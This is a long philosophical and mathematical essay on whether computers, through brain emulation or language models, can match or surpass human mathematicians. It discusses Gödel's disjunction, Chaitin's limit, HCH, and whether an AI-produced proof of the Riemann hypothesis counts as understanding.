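Neuroscientists call this kind of copying whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a copy that behaves like the original because it works in the same way inside. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up.

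Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. It would certainly have to include which neurons connect to which. It might also need the strength of each connection, the way connections change with experience, and the hundreds of signalling chemicals that affect how neurons behave.

The most advanced work is on fruit flies. On 3 September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *A connectomics milestone*. The map contains about 166,000 neurons. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

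A map like this records how many connections run between each pair of neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it or the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). One well-known model fills these gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and finding a single overall connection strength by trial and error. It still reproduces some simple behaviour, partly because the wiring of the brain is very similar from one fly to the next. But Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies", despite viral videos of virtual flies playing video games.

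In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the fly walks and grooms itself but can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. A simulated mathematician with the same defect couldn't learn a new definition.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as the fly. The largest piece anyone has mapped in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, and experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the software's tracing of each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take one person about 150 million years of full-time work.

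Better software could make brain mapping much cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost could fall towards a dollar per neuron by 2030, and gives a budget of $100 billion for a human brain. But the McGovern Institute at MIT reports an estimate that a complete map of even a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

Simulating a person's brain would require knowing how each neuron behaves, as well as having a map of the brain. Researchers can record most of the neurons at work in small animals, but Zanichelli and colleagues think this will probably never be possible for a whole human brain. If they're right, researchers would have to infer what the neurons do from their structure, which nobody yet knows how to do.

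Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by training a model to predict brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train such a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help them understand how brains work. This disagreement wouldn't matter for the present argument, provided the model's predictions stayed accurate while the person was thinking about something new.

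Turing's desert island is still a good comparison, except that paper, which stood for computer storage, is now much easier to get. He guessed that imitating a brain would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one in Manchester. Any phone now exceeds that, but we still don't know what program to write.

### 1,000 years of thought in 36.5 days

Suppose somebody builds the simulation and it runs 10,000 times as fast as a living brain, as in Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence. It would do 1,000 years of thinking in 36.5 days. The 167 years between Riemann's paper and the 2026 proof would take it about six days.

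Present hardware is nowhere near this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation with 86 billion simplified neurons that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Its designers estimated the wiring from brain scans, so it wasn't a copy of any particular person. To run at 10,000 times human speed, it would have to be roughly a million times faster, and more realistic neurons would need even more computing power. No obvious physical barrier rules this out, because transistors can switch billions of times a second and neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. The main difficulties are memory and moving data between processors.

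A very fast simulated mathematician would also struggle to collaborate with people working at normal speed. If a colleague took a day to answer an email, the simulated mathematician would experience a wait of 27 years. This is a good reason to simulate the whole department and not just its best member, so that the mathematicians can work together at the same speed.

### One fast mind or many copies?

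With enough hardware, you could instead run 10,000 copies of a mathematician at normal speed. Together they would also do 1,000 years of thinking in 36.5 days. This is as good as having one fast mathematician if the work divides into separate pieces, such as 10,000 cases to check. But suppose a tenth of the work has to happen in order, because each idea depends on the one before. That part would take 100 years at normal speed, however many copies you ran, while the fast mathematician would still finish all the work in 36.5 days.

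Copies also tend to repeat one another's work. If they start out identical, receive the same input and run without randomness, they will all write the same paper. Small differences would soon make their work diverge, but they would still share training, favourite methods and opinions about what is hopeless.

A thousand copies of one mathematician can be much less likely to solve a problem than a thousand different mathematicians. Suppose that only ten of 1,000 mathematicians know the trick that a problem needs, and each of those ten has a 10% chance of solving it this year. If all 1,000 work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If you instead pick one at random and make 1,000 copies, the chance is only about 1%. The copies are almost certain to succeed if the original knows the trick, but 99 times out of 100 the original won't know it, and all the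 copies will fail.

You could reduce the problem by having the copies study different subjects for a few years before they started, or by copying many different people. One big advantage of copying over hiring is that you have to train a specialist only once.

### What the simulation would be better at

If the argument works, a computer can prove whatever the mathematicians can, so people are not fundamentally stronger than every machine. Lucas and Penrose therefore have to reject one of the first two steps.

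With fast enough hardware, the computer would also work faster than the people it simulated, so it would be more capable in any contest with a deadline.

A faithful simulation of human mathematicians would not be fundamentally stronger than the originals. It would prove what they would prove, and if they would never accept some axiom, neither would the simulated mathematicians. Simulated people who never died or made lasting mistakes might do better, but that would no longer be a faithful simulation. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains better doesn't produce more intelligent systems, so going further would require modifying the simulated brains or using another method.

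### Is it the computer that does the mathematics?

You might object that a computer that simulates human mathematicians only hosts them. When somebody proves a theorem in an office, we don't say that the building proved it, and the computer may seem to play the same role as the building.

But a building can't prove anything once the mathematicians leave, and they can carry on their work somewhere else. The simulated mathematicians are part of what the computer is doing, and every step towards their proof is a step in a program. The original question was what a computer can do, and proving a theorem this way would be something a computer does.

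The objection is stronger if it is about credit. Turing argued in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that when a program does something interesting that its programmers hadn't anticipated, we should say the machine originated it. A simulated Andrew Wiles who proved a new theorem would pass this test. But the talent behind the proof would have come from the real Wiles, so many people would hesitate to call this a victory of machines over people. They could accept that a computer can match mathematicians and still want to see one do it without copying anybody.

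Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block question whether a perfect copy of someone's behaviour would understand anything. Chalmers believes that a copy of the brain's internal workings would, but he sets the issue aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Behaviour is enough for comparing proofs, because Lean would accept the simulation's proofs whether or not the simulation understood them. Someone who thinks the goal of mathematics is understanding would still need to know whether the simulation understands anything.

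### Language models are not copies of mathematicians

The simulation argument is about what some possible computer could do. Claude and ChatGPT are not that computer, because they learned largely from things people wrote and were not copied from a brain. They are more like the model trained on a diary.

That model would be unreliable about anything the diary left out, but in 2026 language models proved theorems that weren't in anybody's writings. It helps that mathematics is easier to check than a childhood memory, since Lean rejects an invalid proof. The language models' success shows that a machine can do new mathematics without being a faithful copy of a mathematician. It doesn't show that they think as mathematicians do, and they may have weaknesses that no mathematician has. If they turned out to be permanently bad at some part of mathematics, a simulation of the people who are good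 at it would still be possible.

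## What could simulated mathematicians prove if they never died, tired or erred?

A faithful simulation of a mathematics department would reproduce its members' ageing, so it would stop proving theorems once the last of them had died. Its owners could edit the program to remove ageing and fatigue, supply unlimited simulated paper, and try to make sure that every mistake was eventually corrected. These idealised mathematicians could prove things that no actual person will live long enough to prove. A machine might still be able to prove something that they never could.

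### What the idealisation adds

Only a mathematician who never dies or stops working could produce a list of theorems that no program can match. A mortal mathematician proves only finitely many theorems, and for every finite list there is a program that prints it.

Simulated mathematicians who lived forever would still run out of new theorems if they had limited room to store their work. A computer with ten bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states. If it takes no input and makes no random choices, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, and from then on it repeats itself forever. A simulated department has far more memory, but it would eventually repeat itself too if its notes and library couldn't grow.

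It is also unclear who the idealised mathematician is. Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, considers both one person with unlimited time and all present and future mathematicians pooling their efforts. A community benefits from newcomers, who may try methods their elders have ruled out. But it needs a rule for disagreements. If some members adopt the continuum hypothesis as an axiom and others adopt its negation, a list of everything any member accepts will be inconsistent.

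Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems*, suggests counting as proved whatever the majority accepts. This could include very complicated proofs, because most mathematicians would accept a proof that a computer had checked. Savelyev's example was a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2020.

Mistakes matter more the longer mathematicians live. Suppose a department has one chance in a million each year of permanently accepting a false theorem. Its chance of avoiding this is about 90% over 100,000 years, but only about one in 22,000 over ten million. Over an endless future, any fixed yearly risk makes such a mistake almost certain. The department could keep the total risk small by checking each new theorem more times than the one before, provided that the checks didn't all miss the same mistakes.

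Feferman points out that even people who corrected every mistake might not be able to prove that they were consistent. He adds that they would have to understand statements of unlimited length. A person with an ordinary brain and unlimited paper could read such a statement a line at a time, but might forget the beginning long before reaching the end.

### Gödel's disjunction

On 26 December 1951 Gödel lectured to the American Mathematical Society on what his theorems imply about the mind. He argued that at least one of these claims is true:

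- The human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics.
- Some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human mind could conceive would settle them.

This is Gödel's disjunction. He had in mind problems such as whether x² − 61y² = 1 has a solution in positive whole numbers. (It does, but the smallest possible y is 226,153,980.) Logicians later showed that any question about whether a program runs forever can be restated as whether some equation has whole-number solutions.

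Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out Gödel's reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Let K be the set of all statements about whole numbers that the idealised mathematician can prove. Assume that they are all true and include the theorems of Peano arithmetic.
2. Suppose that some machine prints exactly the statements in K. Then K is the set of theorems of a formal system.
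3. This system is sound, so it is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, it can't prove its own consistency, so Con(K) is true but isn't in K.
4. The negation of Con(K) is false, so it isn't in K either.
5. The idealised mathematician can therefore never settle whether Con(K) is true.

So if a machine can match the idealised mathematician, the mathematician can't solve every problem. Both of Gödel's claims could also be true, since a mind that no machine can match might still be unable to solve some problems.

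The argument works only if the idealised mathematician is at least consistent. Feferman notes that an inconsistent mathematician could "prove" the answer to any problem, along with its negation, so a machine that prints every statement would match such a mathematician.

Gödel thought that either claim would count against materialism. If no machine can match the mind, the mind is more than the brain, which seems to be a finite machine. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, mathematics can't be purely our own creation, because creators know everything about what they create. This last step is weak, since people invented the rules of chess and nobody knows whether White can force a win.

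Cheng reports a consensus that Gödel's argument for the disjunction is definitive, while nobody has compelling evidence for or against either claim on its own. *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) disputes this consensus. It objects to Gödel calling the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", arguing that a conclusion about human minds must also rest on assumptions from outside mathematics. This objection to his description is fair, but the five steps still prove that the disjunction holds for any reasoner who fits the assumptions. They don't establish whether an idealised person would fit them.

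Gödel believed that no machine can match the mind and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he admitted that he couldn't prove either claim. Lucas and Penrose tried to prove the first, and most logicians think they failed.

Nobody has found an example of an absolutely unsolvable equation, meaning one for which nobody could ever settle whether it has a solution, because proving that an equation was unsolvable would settle the question. If the equation had a solution, someone with enough time could find it by trying numbers, so the proof would also show that it has none. We might one day prove that such equations exist, but we could never prove that a particular equation is one of them.

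Koellner has also studied the two claims in the theory he built to analyse Penrose's later argument. According to Cheng, the theory proves Gödel's disjunction but can't prove or refute either claim on its own. Koellner suspects that if the claims have definite meanings, they may themselves be absolutely undecidable.

### Knowing that you are a machine, but not which one

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt worked out what an idealised mathematician could know about being a machine. He used a formal theory in which "know" means "be able to prove with mathematical certainty". Koellner lists its main assumptions about the idealised mathematician, who

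- knows every truth of pure logic,
- knows whatever follows by logic from other things they know,
- knows only truths,
- knows that they know whatever they know.

These assumptions are very generous. Koellner points out that most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has fundamental particles. He grants the assumptions anyway, because they should make it easier to prove that people surpass machines. If even this idealized mathematician might be a machine, that is a serious problem for Lucas and Penrose, who argue that people do surpass machines.

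Reinhardt showed that these assumptions are consistent with the claim that some machine proves exactly what the idealised mathematician proves. He conjectured that the idealised mathematician could also know that such a machine exists, and Timothy Carlson proved this conjecture in 2000. But Reinhardt showed that the idealised mathematician can't know which machine it is.

Benacerraf had reached a similar conclusion about himself in 1967. Reinhardt and Carlson proved that this conclusion involves no contradiction, at least under these assumptions. Anyone who wants to prove that people aren't machines will therefore need to assume something more, although the result doesn't show that people are machines.

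The idealised mathematician couldn't solve the problem by searching through all possible machines because, as Cheng explains, Rice's theorem implies that no program can pick out exactly the machines that match a given one. But Gödel allowed in a footnote to his lecture that brain science might one day establish with "empirical certainty" both that the brain is a machine and how its mathematical part works.

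### Could the simulated people outdo their own program?

Suppose the simulation is a program that receives no input after it starts. It prints a theorem only when the mathematicians have finished checking it, and everything it prints is true. Let S be the set of all statements that follow from the printed theorems, and assume that S includes Peano arithmetic.

A program can list S, so Gödel's theorems apply. Con(S) is true, but the simulated mathematicians will never print it. A second program could run the simulation, add Con(S) as an axiom and print everything that follows. This program would be sound and only slightly longer than the original, and it would prove strictly more than the simulated mathematicians.

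Inventing new axioms doesn't help the simulated mathematicians. According to Cheng, Gödel thought this ability set the mind apart from Turing machines. But if the simulated mathematicians adopt a new axiom after a million years, their program was always going to make them do so. The axiom is therefore already in S, and Con(S) asserts the consistency of a system that includes it.

If the simulated mathematicians' library contained a copy of the program that runs them, they could study it, find that it describes their department in detail, and become convinced that it is theirs. Since they also trust their own theorems, they could reasonably conclude, informally, that Con(S) is true and that the stronger system is sound.

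They could never publish this conclusion as a theorem, because S would then contain Con(S), which is impossible if S is consistent. So if they publish only truths, their standards of proof must rule out this argument. Perhaps they would say that the copy in the library is only evidence about which program they are, or that a good record isn't proof that they are reliable.

They might instead ask a second department to check them. Department B could study department A's program, decide to trust it, and publish "A is consistent" as a theorem. But A could not then prove that B is consistent. If it did, it could reason as follows: "If we were inconsistent, B could discover the contradiction by running our program. B would then have proved both that we are consistent and that we aren't. But B is consistent, so we must be too." A would have proved its own consistency, which no consistent department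 can do.

### A limit set by the length of the program

In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin found a different limit on closed programs. Some strings of 0s and 1s have short descriptions. For example, a program of a few dozen characters can print a million 0s. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, but Chaitin showed that a program can prove this about a particular string only up to a certain length, which depends on the length of the program.

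Suppose that the simulation, including all the details of the simulated brains, is a program of 10^18 binary digits. Could it ever print a theorem of the form "No program shorter than 2 × 10^18 digits prints the string s"? If it could, we could write this program:

1. Run the simulation until it prints a theorem of that form.
2. Print the string s that the theorem mentions.

This program contains the simulation and a few extra instructions, so it is only slightly longer than 10^18 digits. Yet it prints s, so the theorem that no program shorter than 2 × 10^18 digits can print s would be false. The simulated mathematicians print only truths, so they never print a theorem of that form about any string.

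The simulated mathematicians can still prove by counting that more than 99.9% of strings of 3 × 10^18 digits have no program that short, but they can't prove it for any particular string. They could toss a real coin 3 × 10^18 times and be practically certain that the result was an example, but the coin would supply information from outside the program, and they still wouldn't have a proof.

Running the simulation for longer doesn't raise Chaitin's limit, because the program stays the same length. A longer program doesn't necessarily prove more either, since most of the digits that encode a simulated brain might record its childhood memories. We also can't tell from the limit whether the mathematicians can settle a short question such as Goldbach's conjecture.

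### What if they can change their minds?

Real mathematicians sometimes withdraw theorems. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. So it may be more realistic to let the simulated mathematicians publish provisional results and count only those they never withdraw.

A machine can start by guessing that every program runs forever, then withdraw the guess for any program that stops. Putnam called this method trial and error. The machine's final answers solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. Turing proved that no computer can solve this problem unless it can revise its answers.

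But nobody knows which answers are final. Savelyev describes a similar machine for equations. If it tried to solve x² − 61y² = 1 by testing y = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it would keep the answer "no solution" through 226,153,979 failures and then change it. If you could calculate, for each program or equation, how long to wait before trusting the machine, you could settle every halting question by waiting that long, which Turing proved impossible.

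Trial and error also gets around Chaitin's limit. To find the length of the shortest program that prints a string, simulated mathematicians could start with a program that contains the string and run all the shorter programs in parallel. They would lower their answer whenever a program shorter than their current best printed the string. They would eventually have the right answer for every string, though they wouldn't know when they had reached it.

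Idealising mathematicians can therefore add much more power than the word "idealised" suggests. If an idealised mathematician is someone whose withdrawn claims we ignore, even a department that an ordinary computer can simulate may produce a final list of truths that no computer can print without retractions. As Savelyev argues, Gödel's disjunction then tells us very little about the mind. We could call the mathematicians superior to every machine, but we would have to say the same of the simple program for the halting problem, which has no mathematical insight.

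Savelyev therefore asks what happens to Gödel's theorems when retractions are allowed on both sides. A claim is *stable* if the machine makes it at some point and never withdraws it afterwards. The machine is *stably consistent* if its stable claims don't lead to a contradiction. Mistakes don't matter as long as the machine eventually withdraws them.

A machine that can revise its verdicts can avoid incompleteness even if those verdicts eventually become stable and consistent. Such a machine could go through every statement about whole numbers in some order, accepting each one unless it finds a contradiction with Peano arithmetic and the statements it has already accepted. If a contradiction turns up later, it revises its choices. Its verdict on each statement eventually stops changing, and the final verdicts contain no contradictions.

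But some of its verdicts are false. For example, if "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" comes first on the list, the machine accepts it and never finds a contradiction. It then claims that some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, while denying this of every particular number. Savelyev excludes such machines with a stronger condition called stable 1-consistency. Under this condition, if the stable claims imply that some number has a property that a simple calculation can check, they must not also rule out every particular number.

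For any machine that meets this condition and accepts basic arithmetic, Savelyev constructs a true statement that doesn't follow from the machine's stable claims, so incompleteness applies even to reasoners that can correct their mistakes forever. If the stable claims include Peano arithmetic, they also can't prove that the machine is stably 1-consistent.

Savelyev uses this result to restate Gödel's disjunction for humanity. Either human brains use processes that no Turing machine can compute, or there is a true statement of arithmetic that humanity will never permanently settle. This version allows mathematicians to make errors, but their lasting claims must be 1-consistent. Savelyev finds it inconceivable that they aren't, because human knowledge seems to converge on the truth. That is plausible for the mathematics we have, but it is harder to be sure about an endless future, since we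 have only a few thousand years of evidence.

### A tree of people who each have an hour

An idealised mathematician doesn't have to be immortal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an alternative called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has limited time to answer a question but can pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same.

Suppose that everyone works for an hour and asks ten questions, and that there are six layers of helpers below the person at the top. The tree contains 1,111,111 people, who together do about 550 years of full-time work. If everyone asks their ten questions at once, the answer could be ready after about seven hours, which is too little time for anyone to grow old or very tired.

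A program that simulates the person can simulate the whole tree of copies, so HCH is a computable idealisation. If the trees can grow without limit and give only true answers, a program can list every theorem they would ever prove. Gödel's and Chaitin's limits therefore apply to HCH too.

A large enough tree of people can find any proof by exhaustive search. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, the person at the top could divide the possible first symbols into ten groups of ten and give each group to a helper. Each helper would then give one symbol to each of ten more people. Choosing one symbol takes two layers, so 2,000 layers would cover every string of 1,000 symbols. Each person at the bottom would check whether their string was a proof. This would take about 10^2000 people, none of whom would need to understand the theorem.

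A tree of practical size has to rely on insight, and people who work for only an hour may not be able to develop much. Since his student days, Alpöge had been learning the tools he brought to the Riemann hypothesis. A helper who knew nothing about automorphic forms couldn't learn the subject in an hour. Even a very good written summary would take up some of that hour, and it might not convey a specialist's sense of which ideas are worth trying.

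You could reply that the helpers can be copies of a specialist, and that a helper who doesn't understand a summary can ask others to explain parts of it. This would work well for existing knowledge, but it is less clear that it would work for a new theory, which may need one person to hold many unfinished ideas in mind for years. Giving each helper ten years would largely solve this problem, but then the helpers would also need to cope with ageing and fatigue.

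Copies also share the original person's mistakes. If that person misunderstands a definition, a vote among a thousand copies won't help. Independent mistakes add up too. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the tree of 1,111,111 people has about a 67% chance of making at least one mistake, though checking could catch many such mistakes.

### Which idealised mathematicians are unbeatable?

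If the simulated mathematicians print only true statements and never retract them, a slightly longer program can beat them by adding Con(S), the statement that S is consistent. If they are allowed to retract claims, they can beat every computer that isn't. But a computer that is also allowed retractions can match them by running the simulation, and if their stable claims are true, it can then beat them by adding the statement Savelyev constructs.

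The idealised mathematicians would be unbeatable at arithmetic only if they could correctly settle every question about whole numbers, leaving nothing for a machine to prove. If a computer can simulate them, they can't do this, even with unlimited time, paper and care.

To settle every question in arithmetic, simulated mathematicians would need something like the ability to finish an infinite task. A mathematician with this ability could test Goldbach's conjecture on one even number in half a minute, the next in a quarter of a minute, the next in an eighth, and so on. After one minute she would have tested them all and would know whether the conjecture is true. Harder questions in arithmetic would require infinite tasks within infinite tasks, but she could settle any of them with enough levels of nesting.

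A mathematician who can finish infinitely many tests is hardly a person any more. By the hundredth number she has less than 10⁻²⁸ seconds for each test, which isn't long enough for light to cross an atom. She would beat every ordinary computer, but only because we let her finish infinitely many steps and limited the computer to finitely many. Computation beyond what a Turing machine can do is called hypercomputing, and *The Code of Mathematics* (Müller-Stach, 2026) treats its existence as an open question. If it does exist, somebody might build a machine that does it too.

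## Is a proof that nobody understands better mathematics?

Speed, capability and fundamental strength all depend on which statements a reasoner can prove. Many mathematicians think proving statements is only a means to understanding them. If they are right, a machine could prove far more than people can and still not be the better mathematician.

### Why an oracle wouldn't be enough

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, however many theorems they produce. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) quotes this central claim.

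Two proofs of the same fact show the difference. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The rule works for n = 1, and because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², whenever it works for n it also works for n + 1. This proves the rule, but you may still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. The second proof starts with a square of n rows of n dots. To make the next square, you add n dots along the bottom, n down the side and one in the corner, which is 2n + 1 dots, the next odd number.

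In Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), the presenter played a clip of the mathematician Steven Strogatz predicting that computers would become oracles that tell us truths we can't understand. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, said that mathematicians would find this unsatisfactory. When a proof doesn't explain its conclusion, they look for one that does, and they celebrate new proofs of old theorems almost as much as proofs of new ones. They would have little reason to do so if they only wanted to know what is true.

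In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), the mathematician David Bessis argues from his own career that theorems are a poor measure of mathematicians. He made his name by proving a conjecture about reflection groups, but he thinks his better work was a definition the proof depended on, which came from a preprint he never submitted to a journal. Judging mathematicians by their theorems did little harm in the past, because solving a famous problem usually took a new concept, so a proof was good evidence that somebody had found one. Bessis thinks AI is breaking this link between proofs and new concepts. Tao makes a similar argument from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it directly.

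Bessis admits that this looks like a convenient excuse now that machines are starting to win, but Thurston wrote his essay decades before any machine threatened mathematicians. A better objection is that mathematicians kept giving the best jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants to change this by giving academic credit for new and compelling explanations, much as is now done for solving open problems.

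### Using a theorem you don't understand

Someone who thinks truth is the main product of mathematics can point out that you don't need to understand a proof to use the theorem. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof in November made those results unconditional.

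One example is a test for primes that Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Eric Bach later sharpened. To test a number n, you do a quick calculation with each whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)², which is just over 100,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. If n passes them all, it is prime, provided that the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge and Claude proved that it does. Programmers can now rely on the test without knowing about the theta lifts used in the proof.

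Many mathematicians rely on the classification of finite simple groups, but hardly any of them have read its whole proof, which fills well over 10,000 journal pages.

A proof can also come before the best explanation, and the explanation can matter more. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, with a gap, that no general formula like the one for quadratics solves equations whose highest power is x⁵. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824. A few years later Évariste Galois worked out which equations do have such formulas, and why. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

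### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours, because you could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken ruled out more than a thousand larger patterns with similar arguments. They also showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these patterns, so no map needs five colours. The plan is easy to follow, but a computer needed over 1,000 hours to check the patterns.

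According to *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection* (Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, 2017), critics of the proof doubted that the computer was reliable, complained that nobody could survey the whole argument, and objected that a computer doesn't understand what it is doing.

Later work dealt with the doubts about reliability. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a mistake, but it was in the part Appel and Haken had worked out by hand, and they repaired it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that the proof assistant Coq checked in full.

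In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the original proof, gave up and found a simpler one, which used 633 patterns and gave a faster method for colouring maps. That is still too many patterns to check comfortably by hand. Mathematicians had stopped doubting the theorem, but well into the 2020s they still had no short explanation of why four colours are enough.

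### Understanding as a set of abilities

Whether a computer understands a proof depends on what understanding is. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove follow the philosopher Jeremy Avigad in analysing it in terms of abilities. They define understanding a piece of mathematics as having the abilities that mathematicians consider appropriate and valuable for it.

They ask you to imagine interviewing a mathematician for a job. You wouldn't believe somebody who told you that a candidate had the right mental picture of a proof but no mathematical abilities. They find it just as strange to say that a candidate has every relevant ability but doesn't understand the proof. They don't insist on a fixed list of abilities, since two people who both understand a theorem may be able to do different things with it.

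Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes gives some examples:

| Ability | What you could do with Euclid's proof | What AI models had shown by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Show a confused student why the remainder is always 1 | Mixed results, worst on long new proofs |
| Spot the key step | Say that everything depends on adding 1 | Good at finding such steps, less good at pointing them out |
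| Generalise | Prove that infinitely many primes are one less than a multiple of 4 | Some success |
| Transfer the method | Take a list of something other than primes and build an item missing from it | Strong results |

(For the third row, multiply the primes on your list together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result must have a prime factor of the right kind, and that factor can't be on the list.)

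The evidence is strongest for transfer. Claude helped carry Stepanov's method over from equations to the primes, and OpenAI's agents used a solution about fluids without viscosity to attack the Navier–Stokes problem. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares five proofs written in Lean, including one of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, 12 by Zador's measure, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. These figures are rough, because Zador isn't a mathematician and a program sorted the steps.

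The Riemann proof also covers a family of functions, which suggests some ability to generalise, although Alpöge may have been aiming at the whole family from the start.

According to Alpöge, Claude came up with the key step, the chain of theta lifts. Finding such a step is a different skill from helping readers see that it matters. Tao complains that AI-written proofs often explain trivial points at length and the most original parts too briefly. In a proof written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma can show readers where to slow down. Polishing with AI tends to remove these signs.

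Models can still write acceptable proofs of moderate length. Tao reports that in the second round of First Proof, the test that eleven mathematicians began in February, experts marked the answers of four AI systems for correctness and exposition. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer needing at most minor revisions. AI can also introduce established mathematics clearly, as in Dunn's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive guide to the zeta function that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at Dunn's request.

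On the ability account, then, current models understand a good deal of mathematics, though less evenly than a mathematician would.

### Is ability enough?

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove argue that we can't look inside even other people's minds, so we credit people with a mental picture of a proof because of what they can do. They are answering a fictional mathematician who says there is something it is like to understand. On this view, understanding is an experience, or requires a grasp of meaning that no performance can guarantee. They also say that a feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't sufficient because a student can feel they understand a lecture and then fail the exercises.

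This answer explains how we find out whether somebody understands, but understanding might be more than the evidence for it, just as a fever is more than a thermometer reading. You could accept that abilities are good evidence of understanding in people but doubt that they are equally good evidence in a machine, which acquired them differently, and more tests of ability wouldn't remove that doubt.

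Thurston's standard doesn't depend on the answer, because he asked whether mathematics helps *people* to understand. A machine might do that without understanding anything itself. An early program by Herbert Gelernter proved that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. It compared the triangle with its mirror image, ACB. The two have the same sides, so they have the same angles, and the angle at B must equal the angle at C. A reader can learn from this proof, which Delarivière and Van Kerkhove call ingenious, even though they say the program had no appreciation of what it had done.

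### Explaining the Riemann proof

In his April essay, Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. Alpöge released 17 million lines seven months later.

If the main product of mathematics is truth, the proof was a triumph as soon as the checkers accepted it, but if it is understanding, the early verdict was much worse. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, so that in principle anyone could check one without taking someone else's word for it. Anyone can run Lean, but they then have to trust the software.

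"Empty" is too strong, because mathematicians had learned something from the proof within days. They have an outline of the argument and know that it depends on chains of theta lifts. Rubinstein's guide grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day, and the longer version works through the simplest case in full. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

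Other AI proofs have been easier to understand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within two weeks of its release. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Tao also announced a new result about singularities in fluids without viscosity. Alpöge and two colleagues had used AI heavily for that result as well, but they wrote a proof that people can read. So the use of AI doesn't by itself explain the trouble with the Riemann proof.

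Machines are doing much of the work of shortening and explaining the proof. According to Jay, only one of the roughly 175,000 files in the original archive contained any comments. Besides the compact edition of 76,000 lines, Sernau's team and Claude produced an annotated edition of about 300,000 lines for human readers. The annotated edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so shortening a proof doesn't always make it clearer. Zador may still be right to suggest that we feel we understand a theory when it is small enough to run in our heads.

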